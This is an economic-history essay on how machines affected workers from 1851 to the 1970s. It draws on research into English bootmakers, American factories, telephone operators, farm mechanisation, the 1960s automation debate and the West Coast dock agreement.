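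### English bootmakers, 1851–1911

About 220,000 people made boots and shoes in England in 1851, roughly one worker in thirty, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. Most were artisans who worked by hand, and they lived in every county. Binders, usually women, stitched together the leather pieces of the upper. Cordwainers, usually men, were traditional shoemakers. In 1852 the Singer sewing machine mechanised the binders' work in the United States. Organised workers kept the machine out of England in 1855, but manufacturers there were using it by 1858. In at least one district, thousands of bootmakers went on strike for more than a year to stop it.

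The economic historian Hillary Vipond has used the census to find out what happened to them. Vipond (2022), *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*, explains that in 1851 the census office received hundreds of thousands of different descriptions of people's work. Its clerks sorted them into about 800 industries, so a binder and a riveter were both counted as bootmakers, and historians have mostly used those industry totals since. Vipond instead used software to read the original wording, which gave about 15,000 categories. Her results appear in a doctoral thesis, Vipond (2026), *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, and in a paper. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, mentions more than 170 million individual records.

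| | Artisan work | Factory work |
|---|---|---|
| Typical occupations | Cordwainers, binders | Machinists, riveters, foremen |
| Change in jobs, 1851–1911 | 152,000 lost | 144,000 gained |
| Where | Losses in every English county | Nearly half the gains in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire |

The number of bootmakers hardly changed between 1851 and 1911, when it was still about 213,000. Workers with the new machines could produce more than four times as much as hand workers, so the trade must have sold far more boots to keep employing as many people. This is the productivity effect within a single industry. But England's population roughly doubled over the same period, so the trade's share of the population fell sharply.

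The new jobs were also far from many of the people who might have wanted them. Nearly every county lost 90% of its binders, while the sewing machinists who took over their work, also mostly women, were concentrated in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire. Like the hand spinners of the 1790s, married binders in Cornwall could not easily move to follow the work.

Vipond then traced individuals from one census to the next. Machines rarely displaced established bootmakers, particularly men. The artisan trade shrank because young men stopped entering it. Factories spread slowly enough that older men could still find some customers for their skills. Studies of jobs exposed to generative AI have also found fewer openings for young workers.

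Earlier summaries of the project give a different impression. *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond, 2020), a post with the same title as the thesis, reported preliminary figures of about 30,000 women who had suffered technological unemployment and 110,000 men who had suffered "labour displacement". The total has since risen from 140,000 to 152,000, but the interpretation has changed more than the number. Both totals count jobs that disappeared over sixty years, and most of the men who held them in 1851 would have retired or died by 1911 in any case, so neither total is a count of people whom machines put out of work.

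The finding about established bootmakers has limits too. The census did not record pay, so a man listed as a bootmaker in both 1871 and 1881 could have been earning half as much by the second date. Hand-loom weavers had stayed in their trade on falling pay a generation earlier. The evidence is also weaker for women, who are harder to trace because most changed their surnames when they married. Their trade, binding, collapsed faster than the men's.

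American shoemakers did worse. Cockriel (2023) studied a shoemaking machine that manufacturers could license in only a few counties, and compared shoemakers who faced more competition from it with those who faced less. The more exposed men left the trade for lower wages and did not move away, and fewer sons followed their fathers into it. Using a model of how people choose occupations rather than pay records, he estimates that the most exposed shoemakers lost the equivalent of 2.2 years of wages over their lives, and their children 2.5. These estimates still give reason to doubt that the English bootmakers who stayed in the trade were unharmed.

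### The same goods by hand and by machine

In 1894 the US Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll D. Wright, to investigate how machinery affected labour and costs. His agents chose precisely defined products, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade lace shoes. For each product they visited a factory that used the most modern methods and listed every task in order, with the tool, the source of power, the workers' occupations and pay, and the time taken. They made the same list for a producer who used hand methods, adjusted the times to the same quantity of goods, and matched each hand task to whatever had replaced it in the factory.

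Wright published the results in 1899 as the Hand and Machine Labor study, which covered 672 products. The data were so complicated that he could not calculate even an overall average. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) were the first economists to analyse them systematically, in *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*.

A shoemaker working by hand needed 72 tasks to make the lace shoes. He traced the customer's feet and carved a pair of lasts, the wooden forms on which he built the shoes. This alone took him 54 minutes. The factory bought lasts in standard sizes and used them for thousands of pairs. But it divided the work into 173 tasks, 80 of them powered by steam. Some tasks, such as firing the steam engine, had no equivalent in the shoemaker's shop.

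Across 610 manufactured products the averages were as follows.

| | Hand methods | Machine methods |
|---|---|---|
| Labour time for the same goods | 100 | 14 |
| Tasks using steam or water power | 3% | 48% |
| Tasks with no counterpart in the other method | 4% | 33% |
| Share of labour time spent on those tasks | 3% | 16% |

A third of factory tasks were new. About 15% of the new tasks involved looking after the steam engines, which was the work of engineers and firemen, and another 20% or so involved supervising workers or inspecting and packing goods. Atack and colleagues conclude that new tasks raised the demand for labour, because they took up five times as large a share of working time as the abandoned hand tasks had.

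That comparison overstates the contribution of the new tasks, because the factory's total hours were so much smaller. If hand production took 100 hours, the abandoned tasks had used about three of them. The factory took 14 hours, and new tasks used 16% of those, or a little over two. New tasks gave people a larger part of the work that remained, but they did not replace the hours that machine methods saved. A factory had to sell about seven times as much to provide as many hours of work as before. American manufacturing grew enormously and employed a rising share of the workforce, but it took some of its sales from craftsmen elsewhere. Blacksmiths who had made rakes and ploughs for their neighbours could not compete with specialised factories, so they turned to repairs or closed their shops. By the end of the century, the manufacturing census no longer counted them.

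Steam engines accounted for only part of the saving. In the 2019 analysis, switching a task to steam was associated with a cut of about two-thirds in the time it took. But about half of factory tasks used no power, and factory workers also did those much faster than hand workers. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022), in *Mechanization Takes Command?*, attribute only a quarter to a third of the factories' advantage to powered machinery. Finer division of labour and high-volume production also made large contributions.

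The same is true of the loss of skill. In *De-skilling* (2024), Atack, Margo and Rhode sorted workers by occupation into four levels of skill and found that about 36% of the matched operations passed to less skilled people. Factories might have mechanised the operations that were easiest to hand over, so the economists used the verbs in the description of each hand task to predict whether it would be powered, since by then engineers knew how to mechanise some activities and not others. On this estimate, power accounts for only 16% of the de-skilling, and the division of labour accounts for much more. An employer who had split shoemaking into 173 tasks could hire people who knew only one of them, whether or not a machine was involved. Much of what craftsmen blamed on machinery came from this reorganisation, which had begun well before most American factories had steam.

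Wright's agents looked for the most advanced factories, so the sevenfold saving is probably larger than an ordinary factory achieved. For about three-quarters of the products, they reconstructed the hand methods from old records or the memories of people who had used them, in one case as far back as 1813. These problems affect the size of the gap more than the finding that steam explains a minority of it.

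### The engineers' lockout of 1852

Engineering workers built the machines that changed other trades before machines changed their own. The first engineers were millwrights, who built and repaired mill machinery and shaped metal with a hammer, chisel and file. In London in 1813, no member of their societies would work for less than seven shillings a day. According to Burgess's *Technological Change and the 1852 Lock-Out in the British Engineering Industry*, employers could not easily supervise millwrights or train apprentices without them, and the societies used this power to limit the number of apprentices.

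Machine tools, which cut and shape metal automatically, spread quickly between 1835 and 1850, as railways and cotton mills ordered more equipment than the millwrights could make. The planing machine cut the cost of levelling a square foot of cast iron from 12 shillings to a penny. In 1841 a Salford machine-maker said the labourer who minded a planing machine earned 12 to 14 shillings a week, about a third of a London millwright's pay. The manufacturer James Nasmyth boasted that he had gone from employing one boy for every four mechanics to four boys for every mechanic.

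Skilled men had little trouble finding work during the railway boom, but orders collapsed after the financial crisis of 1847. In 1851 the local societies combined into a national union, the Amalgamated Society of Engineers. It told its members in London and Lancashire to refuse piece-work and regular overtime from 1 January 1852, but did not ask employers to remove their machine tools. The union had spent £4,000 in 1851 on members who could not find work, while at Penn's works in Greenwich the engines ran all week and men had to come in on Sundays. Employers wanted the overtime because they had bought expensive machines and needed to keep them running.

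By 10 January employers had locked their workers out. Incomplete newspaper lists include 14 firms in London and 36 in Lancashire, which together employed about 14,000 men. The Lancashire firms averaged about 290 workers each, while 42 Manchester firms that stayed out of the dispute averaged 50. Lancashire firms in the dispute had also bought most of the machine tools that Nasmyth sold in the county. Burgess concludes that heavy investment in machinery made workers militant. It probably did make overtime and piece-work worth fighting about. But whether a firm was listed depended on its employer's decision to lock workers out as well as on the workers' anger, and a union would naturally start with the biggest workshops.

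The employers won. The men's funds ran low, and in April they returned to work on the old terms, including piece-work and overtime. Many employers also made them sign a declaration that they would leave the union. Large numbers signed but stayed in it, and the society recovered within a few years. By 1914 it had well over 100,000 members, but it never gained control of the machines. A second national lockout in 1897 and 1898, over shorter hours and the running of machines, ended with the union accepting that employers could choose who operated them.

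### The printers and the typesetting machine

Printers did better by insisting on running the machine themselves. Presses had become very fast during the nineteenth century, but typesetting was still slow (Library of Congress, 2022). A compositor picked metal letters out of a case one at a time, and somebody had to sort them back after printing. Early typesetting machines set type three times as fast as a very quick compositor, but according to History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded*, they saved money only if employers could hire youths or women cheaply for the sorting. The London Society of Compositors would not allow this, which made the machines unprofitable, so London printers rarely used them. Provincial newspapers, where the union was weaker, used them between 1870 and 1900.

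The Linotype, which a New York newspaper first used in 1886, removed the need to sort type after printing. The operator typed at a keyboard that released small brass moulds, and the machine cast a whole line of type in hot metal. Once used, the metal was melted down again. Unions could therefore no longer keep the machine out by refusing to let cheap labour do the sorting.

In *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, the American economist George Barnett (1926) surveyed how unions had responded to machines, including by opposing them, accepting lower rates for hand work, getting hand workers the jobs on the machines, admitting fewer newcomers and sharing out the work. English bootmakers had opposed machines and lost within a few years. The International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada, sought the new jobs for its members. In 1889 it declared that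 only trained printers should operate typesetting machines and that its local branches should set the wage.

The Linotype gave publishers faster and cheaper typesetting, and union members operated the machines. By 1911 there were 25,000 Linotypes in use in the United States, and according to Printer's Devil's *The Linotype typesetter changed the printing world*, a skilled journeyman ran each one. The union had advantages that the engineers of 1852 lacked. Newspapers could not stockpile editions to sell during a strike, so even a short stoppage was expensive. Linotype work also still benefited from skill in spelling, punctuation and judging how a line would look, whereas an employer could quickly teach a labourer to mind a planing machine.

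The bargain protected existing printers, but it did little for hand compositors who could not master the keyboard, and it shut out the women and young people whom publishers would have hired at lower wages. It also depended on the machine needing a skilled operator, and it broke down when computers made the Linotype obsolete in the 1970s.

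## Electric motors, tractors and dial telephones, 1900–1940

Nineteenth-century factories had gained more from reorganising work than from steam engines, and electricity also did little for factories until they reorganised. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, and from 1896 a long-distance line carried power from Niagara Falls, but productivity in American factories did not rise quickly until after the First World War. Around 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had so far disappointed economists. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he treated the computer and the dynamo, which generates electricity, as "general purpose engines". Many industries can use such a technology, but they must first change how they work.

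### Rebuilding the factory around small motors

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned long iron shafts under the ceilings. Leather belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. All the shafts turned even if only one machine was running. Owners had to put machines where the shafts could reach them, regardless of the order of the work, and often built factories with several storeys to keep the shafts short.

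Most of the first factory owners to buy electric motors used them to turn their existing shafts. According to Faster, Please!'s *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT*, factories began to adopt "unit drive", with a separate motor on each machine, in the 1920s. Owners could then arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them, use overhead cranes where the belts had been, and put up cheaper single-storey buildings. Devine judged in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output that factories got from the same labour and capital.

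Around 1900, steam drove about 80% of factory machinery and electric motors less than 5%. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, put the motors' share at a tenth eight years after the Niagara line opened. That share passed half in the 1920s and reached about 78% by 1929. David attributed the slow start to the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them was not profitable.

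In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) found that American manufacturers' output per combined unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. They credit the electric motor only partly for this change. Wages had also jumped during the war and stayed high as immigration fell, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. Factory output rose by more than half in the 1920s, but factories employed about as many workers in 1929 as in 1919. During the Depression, people who blamed machines for unemployment often pointed to these years.

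### Strikes in electrified Sweden

The share of Swedish parishes connected to an electricity grid rose from under 5% in 1906 to over 40% by 1916. A three-horsepower motor, enough for the common jobs on a farm or in a rural workshop, cost less than an unskilled worker earned in a year. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021), in *More Power to the People*, used this rapid change to test whether new technology leads workers to defend what they have or to demand more.

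Comparing places with and without electricity could mislead, because the grid might have gone first to growing industrial towns where strikes were already common. Molinder and colleagues therefore studied 192 parishes between two large hydroelectric plants, Olidan and Älvkarleby. The state had chosen the sites mainly for their waterfalls and position, and ran a line between them to even out the supply. In 1900 these parishes did not differ much from the rest of Sweden, and they had not had significantly more strikes. The researchers compared the later change in strikes there with the change elsewhere, across 2,470 parishes in all.

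Strikes increased after the line arrived. Molinder and colleagues put the increase at about 11%, but they added one to each parish's strike count before measuring the change. Parishes averaged only 0.3 strikes in the period around 1900, so the estimate amounts to roughly 0.12 to 0.15 extra strikes per parish, an increase of nearly half.

Most of the extra strikes were for higher wages. On the same measure, these rose by almost 10%, while strikes against wage cuts or layoffs rose by 3%. Molinder and colleagues found only two strikes in their records that seemed to be attempts to block a new technology. Electricity had increased the demand for workers, which gave them a good reason to ask for more. The labour force in the newly connected parishes grew by about 11%, and agriculture's share of the population fell by 2.3 percentage points. The increase in strikes came outside farming and in parishes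 that were already industrial, where employers probably found it harder to bring in replacement workers.

This is good evidence about workers in growing industries, but weaker evidence about the people whom electricity harmed. On large farms, electric motors could take over threshing, cleaning and crushing grain, which hired labourers had done. The labourers did not strike more often, but they had no lasting national union until 1918, and refusing to do a job that is about to disappear puts little pressure on an employer. Swedish strike statistics also leave out violence. Strikes are therefore a poor test of whether the losers resented the machines. Molinder and colleagues make a better case for their broader claim, that protests over new technology have more often been demands for a share of the gains than attempts to stop it. The engineers of 1852, who fought over piece-work and overtime,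 fit this claim.

### The telephone operators

Electric motors changed many jobs gradually, but when a city switched to dial telephones, most of its operators' jobs disappeared overnight. At a manual exchange, an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most American telephones, was the country's largest employer in the early 1920s, and about half its workers were operators. Nearly all the operators were white, American-born women, most of them under 26, and the company hired no Black operators until after 1940. In some years 40% of the operators left. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) estimates that almost 14% of white American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

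A dial telephone sends electrical pulses that move switches at the exchange until they reach the right line. Inventors had working equipment by the early 1890s, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, or replace the last manual exchange until 1978, according to Conversable Economist's *Telephone operators the elimination of a job* (2024). Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, set out to explain why this took nearly a century. At first the switches were neither cheaper nor better than operators. But the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers, and in a large city a call might pass through several operators. AT&T turned to machines mainly because its manual network was becoming too complicated to expand. Dial telephones made up 32% of its network in 1930 and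 60% in 1940.

AT&T's regional companies chose their own dates for switching to dial, so similar towns switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939. Preparations took two or three years, but the final switch took a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross found the dates in company archives and in more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers. They concentrated on 2,846 cities with populations of up to 100,000, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

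Feigenbaum and Gross then looked for the operators in the next census. As with the English boot-binders, changes of surname at marriage made this difficult. They solved much of the problem by using records that families had already linked on a public genealogy website. They followed about 27,500 operators for ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

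In cities that kept manual exchanges, about a quarter of telephone operators were still doing the job ten years later. In cities that had switched to dial, the share was eight percentage points, or about a third, lower. Women over 25 fared worst. They were about seven points less likely to have any paid work than their counterparts in manual cities, which accounts for more than half of their lost operating jobs. Among women of all ages who were still working, those from dial cities were about ten points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

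In a survey from the time, the Women's Bureau, part of the US Department of Labor, questioned 78 operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had taken back 18, and 33 had found work elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. The other 27 apparently had no job. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and now earned less.

After a city switched to dial, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80%, but later groups of young women were as likely to be in work as earlier ones. Women aged 21 to 25 more often became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators. Those aged 16 to 20 more often became waitresses, and their occupations paid about 2% less on average than before.

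Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations for the new jobs. Cheaper or faster telephone service cannot explain them, because AT&T usually raised its charges after switching to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. AT&T did not hire more young women for other work either. Most of the extra typing and secretarial jobs were in local industries that had never employed such workers before. Medical stenographers, who took notes for doctors, are one example. This growth looks like the reinstatement effect, but that effect cannot explain the rise in waitressing, which was not a new kind of work.

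The result for young women is less certain than that for existing operators. The average estimated effect on employment is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is wide enough that a loss as large as the number of operating jobs removed remains possible, though unlikely. The effect on wages is also uncertain, because the census first recorded them in 1940, and a change of 10% in either direction could go undetected. Employment also fared worse in cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly hired men.

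The two results differ mainly because experienced operators had spent years learning one company's work, while girls still at school could learn to type instead. The studies also measured different things. One followed individual women, and the other compared successive groups of young women, in which one woman's failure to find a job could be offset by another's success. Most operators would have left within a few years anyway, so the average loss was modest, but losses were heavy for the minority who had made operating a career.

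In English bootmaking, where factories spread slowly, the loss had fallen on people who would have entered the trade rather than on existing workers. When a telephone exchange switched to dial overnight, most of its operators had no work left. Dial telephones took almost sixty years to spread through AT&T's network, but that did not protect operators in Lawrence in 1924. The speed of a change within one workplace may therefore affect existing workers more than its speed across a country.

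### Tractors and the decline of farm work

Farming lost workers on a much larger scale. Early tractors mostly pulled ploughs and drove threshers, and they could not work between rows of growing crops as International Harvester's Farmall, introduced in 1924, could. Tractors saved labour in the fields and the daily work of feeding and caring for horses. They also freed land, since horses and mules had eaten the produce of around a quarter of American cropland. Farmers could use that land to grow more food, which pushed down prices, but people do not eat much more when food becomes cheaper. Unlike in the boot trade, lower prices therefore could not raise sales enough to restore the lost jobs.

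Figures from the US Department of Agriculture show the decline. The count of people includes farmers, their working relatives and hired hands.

| Year | Farm workers as a share of all US workers | People working on farms | Tractors on farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 41% | – | Hardly any |
| 1910 | – | 13.6 million | 1,000 |
| 1930 | 21.5% | 12.5 million | 920,000 |
| 1945 | 16% | 10.0 million | 2.4 million |
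| 1970 | 4% | 4.5 million | – |
| 2000 | 2% | – | – |

Farming's share of workers fell by almost half between 1900 and 1930, mostly because other jobs multiplied while the number of people on farms hardly changed. Tractors cannot have started the decline, because there were almost none before the First World War. Electricity also drew people away from farming, and Molinder and colleagues cite an estimate that it accounts for about 18% of the fall in the share of Americans who were farmers between 1910 and 1940.

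No official series records why people left farming, but the totals allow a rough test of whether farmers were forced out or their children chose other work. If people farm for 40 to 50 years, 2% to 2.5% of them retire or die each year. Between 1910 and 1940 the number of people working on farms fell by about 0.7% a year, so children choosing other work could account for the whole fall, even if no farmer gave up early. Between 1945 and 1970 the number fell by more than 3% a year, to 4.5 million. If no young person had taken up farming in those years, retirement and death alone would have left about 3.8 to 5 million. Children's choices could therefore explain the whole fall only if very few young people took up farming. Some certainly did, so a good many people probably left in mid-career, but these totals cannot show how many.

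Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2022), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, studied dozens of countries and found that new generations entering the workforce accounted for nearly half of the fall in farm employment. The rest came from people leaving farming during their working lives, though many of them must have left by choice for better pay.

National totals also don't show the eviction of sharecroppers in the South, who farmed somebody else's land for part of the crop. Their number fell from about 776,000 in 1930 to 541,000 in 1940, before mechanical cotton pickers were in general use. From 1933 the federal government paid landowners to plant less cotton. Some landowners evicted their sharecroppers and hired day labourers when they needed them. Tractors made this easier, and landowners often bought them with the subsidy.

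People left farms more easily when there were jobs to go to. Between 1930 and 1933, as factories closed, the number of Americans living on farms rose by nearly two million, although farms had more tractors than ever before.

### Keynes and the dispute over machines in the Depression

Keynes wrote "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" as a talk for students before the Depression, and published it in 1930, when unemployment was rising fast. People now remember it for the phrase "technological unemployment", but it is optimistic. Keynes called this unemployment a "temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that within a hundred years the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high. People might then work fifteen hours a week, and their hardest problem would be how to use their leisure.

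Output per person in the United States is now roughly seven times its 1930 level, in line with Keynes's prediction, but full-time workers still commonly work about forty hours a week, more than he expected. He had assumed people would take much of the gain as leisure once they had met their basic needs. He did not say how long the temporary phase of technological unemployment would last or who would support people through it.

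In the United States, unemployment rose from about 3% in 1929 to 25% in 1933, and many people blamed machines. In the winter of 1932–33 a group of engineers called the Technocrats won wide publicity by arguing that machinery had made the existing economy unworkable. Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1938 that technological unemployment was a myth for the economy as a whole, because new industries created jobs, but accepted that it could be a disaster for a town whose mill had closed. President Franklin Roosevelt was still worried in January 1940, when he told Congress that the country had not found a way to employ "the surplus of our labor" that efficient industry had created.

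Machines are unlikely to have caused the slump. Factories had mechanised fastest in the 1920s, when unemployment was mostly low because shops, offices and building firms were hiring. Between 1929 and 1933 total output fell by more than a quarter. If machines had been replacing workers, output should have held up while employment fell. Employers were also buying less machinery. AT&T slowed its conversion to dial telephones, and farmers bought far fewer tractors. In *The General Theory* (1936), Keynes attributed mass unemployment to a shortage of spending.

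It is more plausible that machines helped to slow the recovery. By 1937 output was back to about its 1929 level, but about 14% of workers were still unemployed, or 9% if people on government work schemes count as employed. The workforce had grown, and each worker could produce more. In a federal report of 1937, the economist David Weintraub calculated that output would have to be 20% higher than in 1929 to bring unemployment back down to its 1929 level. In that sense rising productivity made unemployment harder to reduce, but wartime spending still brought it down to just over 1% by 1944. The armed forces had taken about 11 million people by then, but civilian employment had also grown by more than six million since 1940, with more machinery in use than ever.

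New kinds of work kept appearing during the Depression. Esposito and Zhang report that in 1940 almost 10% of American labour was in job titles added to the census during the 1930s. But displaced workers had less chance of getting such jobs where the slump was deepest. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the switch to dial telephones did reduce young women's employment in the cities the Depression hit hardest, and that the loss grew with the severity of the slump.

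## The automation debate in the United States, 1945–1970

Unemployment was only 2.9% in 1953, although many Americans had expected the Depression to return after the Second World War. After the Korean War, unemployment rose in each recession and never fell all the way back in the recovery that followed. In the early 1960s it was still at least 5.5%. Manufacturers and journalists had meanwhile adopted a new word, "automation", and many people thought automation was causing the unemployment.

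Delmar Harder, a vice-president at Ford, popularised the word "automation" in the late 1940s for machinery that moved parts from one machine to the next without manual handling. With ordinary machine tools, a worker had to lift each engine block into place, clamp it and remove it. A transfer machine carried the block along a row of tools that each did one operation, while a few workers watched the controls.

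The word "automation" soon covered two other developments. One was feedback control, in which a machine measures its own results and corrects itself, as a thermostat does. Instruments in oil refineries began to adjust valves that men had turned by hand after reading a gauge. The other was the electronic computer, which government offices, insurers and banks bought in the 1950s to handle payrolls, bills and accounts. The idea of combining all three so that a computer could run a whole factory alarmed people most, but hardly any factory worked that way in the early 1960s.

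### The Triple Revolution memorandum

The historian Andrew McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, describes an "automation panic" in the press and among the public in the mid-1960s. Its best-known document is a memorandum that the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent to President Lyndon Johnson on 22 March 1964. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. Life magazine (1964) called them "far-out thinkers". The memorandum's three revolutions were nuclear weapons, the demand for human rights, and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, which the signers believed would bring almost unlimited output with less and less human labour.

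The committee concluded that private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years. It reported that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the post-war average, and that a durable machine might cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. Official unemployment was about 4 million, but the committee put the true figure above 8 million, because many people had given up looking for work or could find only part-time jobs. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962.

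The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution argued that jobs would no longer distribute income, so the government should give every family an adequate income as a right. It also said that automation hit Black workers hardest, and that promising them jobs was a "cruel and dangerous hoax".

Some of this evidence was weaker than it looked. Output per hour usually grows quickly as an economy recovers from a recession, as the American economy was doing in 1961, because firms can produce more before they need to hire. The job figures started near the peak of a boom and covered two recessions, so they were bound to look poor.

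### The commission's answer

In August 1964 Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* wrote that its purpose was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its fourteen members included the car workers' leader Walter Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson of the computer maker IBM, who joined later. The commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966.

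| | The committee, 1964 | The commission, 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | A new era of production | Faster than before the war, with no sharp break |
| Main cause of unemployment | Machines improving faster than people could keep up | Too little spending |
| Outlook for jobs | Almost no growth in the private sector | 18.3 million more jobs by 1975 |
| Remedy | An income for everyone as a right | Tax and spending policy, public jobs, and an income floor for those who could not work |

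The commission began by working out that if output per hour grows 2.8% a year and the labour force 1.9%, while working hours shrink by 0.3% or 0.4%, output has to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew only 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. The commission calculated that another 0.4% a year would have prevented this. From 1960 output grew by more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965.

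Slow growth in spending and fast growth in productivity would leave the same gap, so arithmetic alone cannot show which was to blame. Better evidence came after Congress cut taxes in early 1964, when unemployment fell even though productivity kept rising. It fell most among the people machines had supposedly made unemployable. In 1965 the rate for workers with eight years of schooling or less dropped from 7.6% to 5.9%, while the rate for college graduates barely moved. The commission pictured workers in a queue, ordered by employers' preferences, in which education determined each person's place. In this account, employers hired further down the queue when total spending rose.

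The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress concluded in 1966 that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", but it acknowledged that displacement caused hardship. Coal mining employment fell 46% between 1947 and 1954, and the commission described miners stranded in places with no other employer. Three union leaders on the commission, including Walter Reuther, signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency.

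### What unemployment did next

Unemployment was 5.0% in August 1964 and 3.8% when the commission reported, according to Conversable Economist (2014). It fell further to 3.4% in early 1969, then rose to about 6% by the end of 1970, in a recession that followed efforts to bring down inflation. Private employers had created millions of jobs, so the committee's forecast was wrong. The commission's own forecast of 88.7 million people in work in 1975 was about three million too high. It had assumed 3% unemployment that year, but the actual rate was 8.5%.

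The Vietnam War lowered the unemployment figures, since the armed forces grew by nearly 900,000 between 1965 and 1968. Even if all the extra recruits had instead been unemployed, the 1968 rate would have been under 5%. War spending also created civilian jobs, an effect that is harder to estimate, and the committee had pointed out how many jobs depended on military budgets. Still, much of the fall in unemployment came before the large military build-up.

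The episode is good evidence that high unemployment does not show that machines are the cause, but much weaker evidence about warnings based on what machines can do. The committee repeated Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz's claim that new machines had, on average, the skills of a high-school graduate, which was far from true of the computers of 1964. The commission looked only ten years ahead. It thought this was safe because a discovery typically took about fourteen years to reach the market and another five to have a large effect, so anything important before 1975 would already be visible. This reasoning depends on technology spreading slowly.

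The national unemployment rate also did not show how particular groups fared. The rate for non-white workers was 9.8% in 1964, about twice the rate for white workers, and it stayed so through the boom. The committee had been right about this disparity, whatever its cause.

### The West Coast dock agreement

Dockworkers on the Pacific coast had already settled the terms on which they would accept machines. Since the 1930s their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had won rules that slowed the work. No sling could lift more than 2,100 pounds. Eight men worked in each hold, and Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes four of them playing cards while the other four loaded. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to be taken off, set on the dock and put back on a pallet before it could be loaded.

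By 1957 Harry Bridges and the union's other leaders thought they could not hold this position. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, writes that lorries and railways were taking coastal cargo from the ships, and that the union feared the government might impose a settlement. The union chose to sell the rules while employers would still pay for them.

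The *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization*, which the Pacific Maritime Association and the longshoremen's union signed on 18 October 1960, gave employers the right to change methods, install machinery and hire no "unnecessary men". The minimum in the hold fell from eight men to four, with two more for unloading by hand and four more for loading. The 2,100-pound load limit survived only where the work had not changed, and double handling ended. The men kept a ban on "speed-up", defined as an excessive burden on an individual, so employers could still raise output per man with machinery or smaller gangs. Men who disputed an order had to carry it out first and complain afterwards, unless safety was at stake.

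In return, employers paid $29 million into a fund over about six years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977), employers could not use higher productivity as a reason to lay off any fully registered man. If machinery cut a man's work below the equivalent of 35 hours a week, the fund would make up his pay, but it would pay nothing for work lost to a decline in trade. The fund also paid for early retirement, at $7,920 a man according to Carlsson. The union could lose up to $13,650 of the employers' contributions for each day of illegal stoppage.

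More than a third of the members voted against the deal. Eric Hoffer, a dockworker and writer, said his generation had no right to "sell for money" conditions that earlier men had won. By Carlsson's figures, employers saved about $200 million by 1966, so the men received about a seventh of the savings through the fund, in addition to wage rises.

For several years the wage guarantee was hardly needed. Trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the hours worked on the docks rose from 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966. About $13 million was left unspent, and the union voted to share it out as bonuses of $1,200. The 1966 contract dropped the guarantee and raised the retirement payment to $13,000.

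Shipping containers then spread. Workers pack these steel boxes away from the ship, and a crane lifts each one aboard whole. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* puts the dock labour needed for one ship at 11,088 hours before containers and about 850 after. By 1977 the ports handled nearly three times as much cargo as in 1960 with half the hours of labour.

Packing the containers had moved to warehouses, many of them staffed by members of another union, the Teamsters. In 1971 the dockworkers struck over this work and a new pay guarantee, and stayed out for 134 days in all. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* for 1969 to 1975, employers agreed to pay a dollar a ton on containers that other workers packed within fifty miles of a port. The charge was a private version of the tax on machines that a British booklet had proposed in 1780,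 but a federal judge struck it down within months. The dockworkers kept a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men and half that for men on probation.

The number of dockworkers, clerks and foremen fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. Retirement and death could account for a fall of about 2% a year, so the union could keep its promise to existing members. Those who stayed did well. From Keesling's figures, the cost to employers of an hour of dock labour works out at $4.13 in 1960 and $15.53 in 1977, a rise of over 80% after inflation. As with the printers and the Linotype, would-be entrants bore most of the loss, because some 5,000 jobs went unfilled. San Francisco also lost most of its port. Carlsson blames the agreement, but the city's cramped piers would probably have lost the container trade to Oakland anyway, because Oakland had open land and direct railway lines.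 American ports and dock unions were still fighting over automation in 2024 and 2025.

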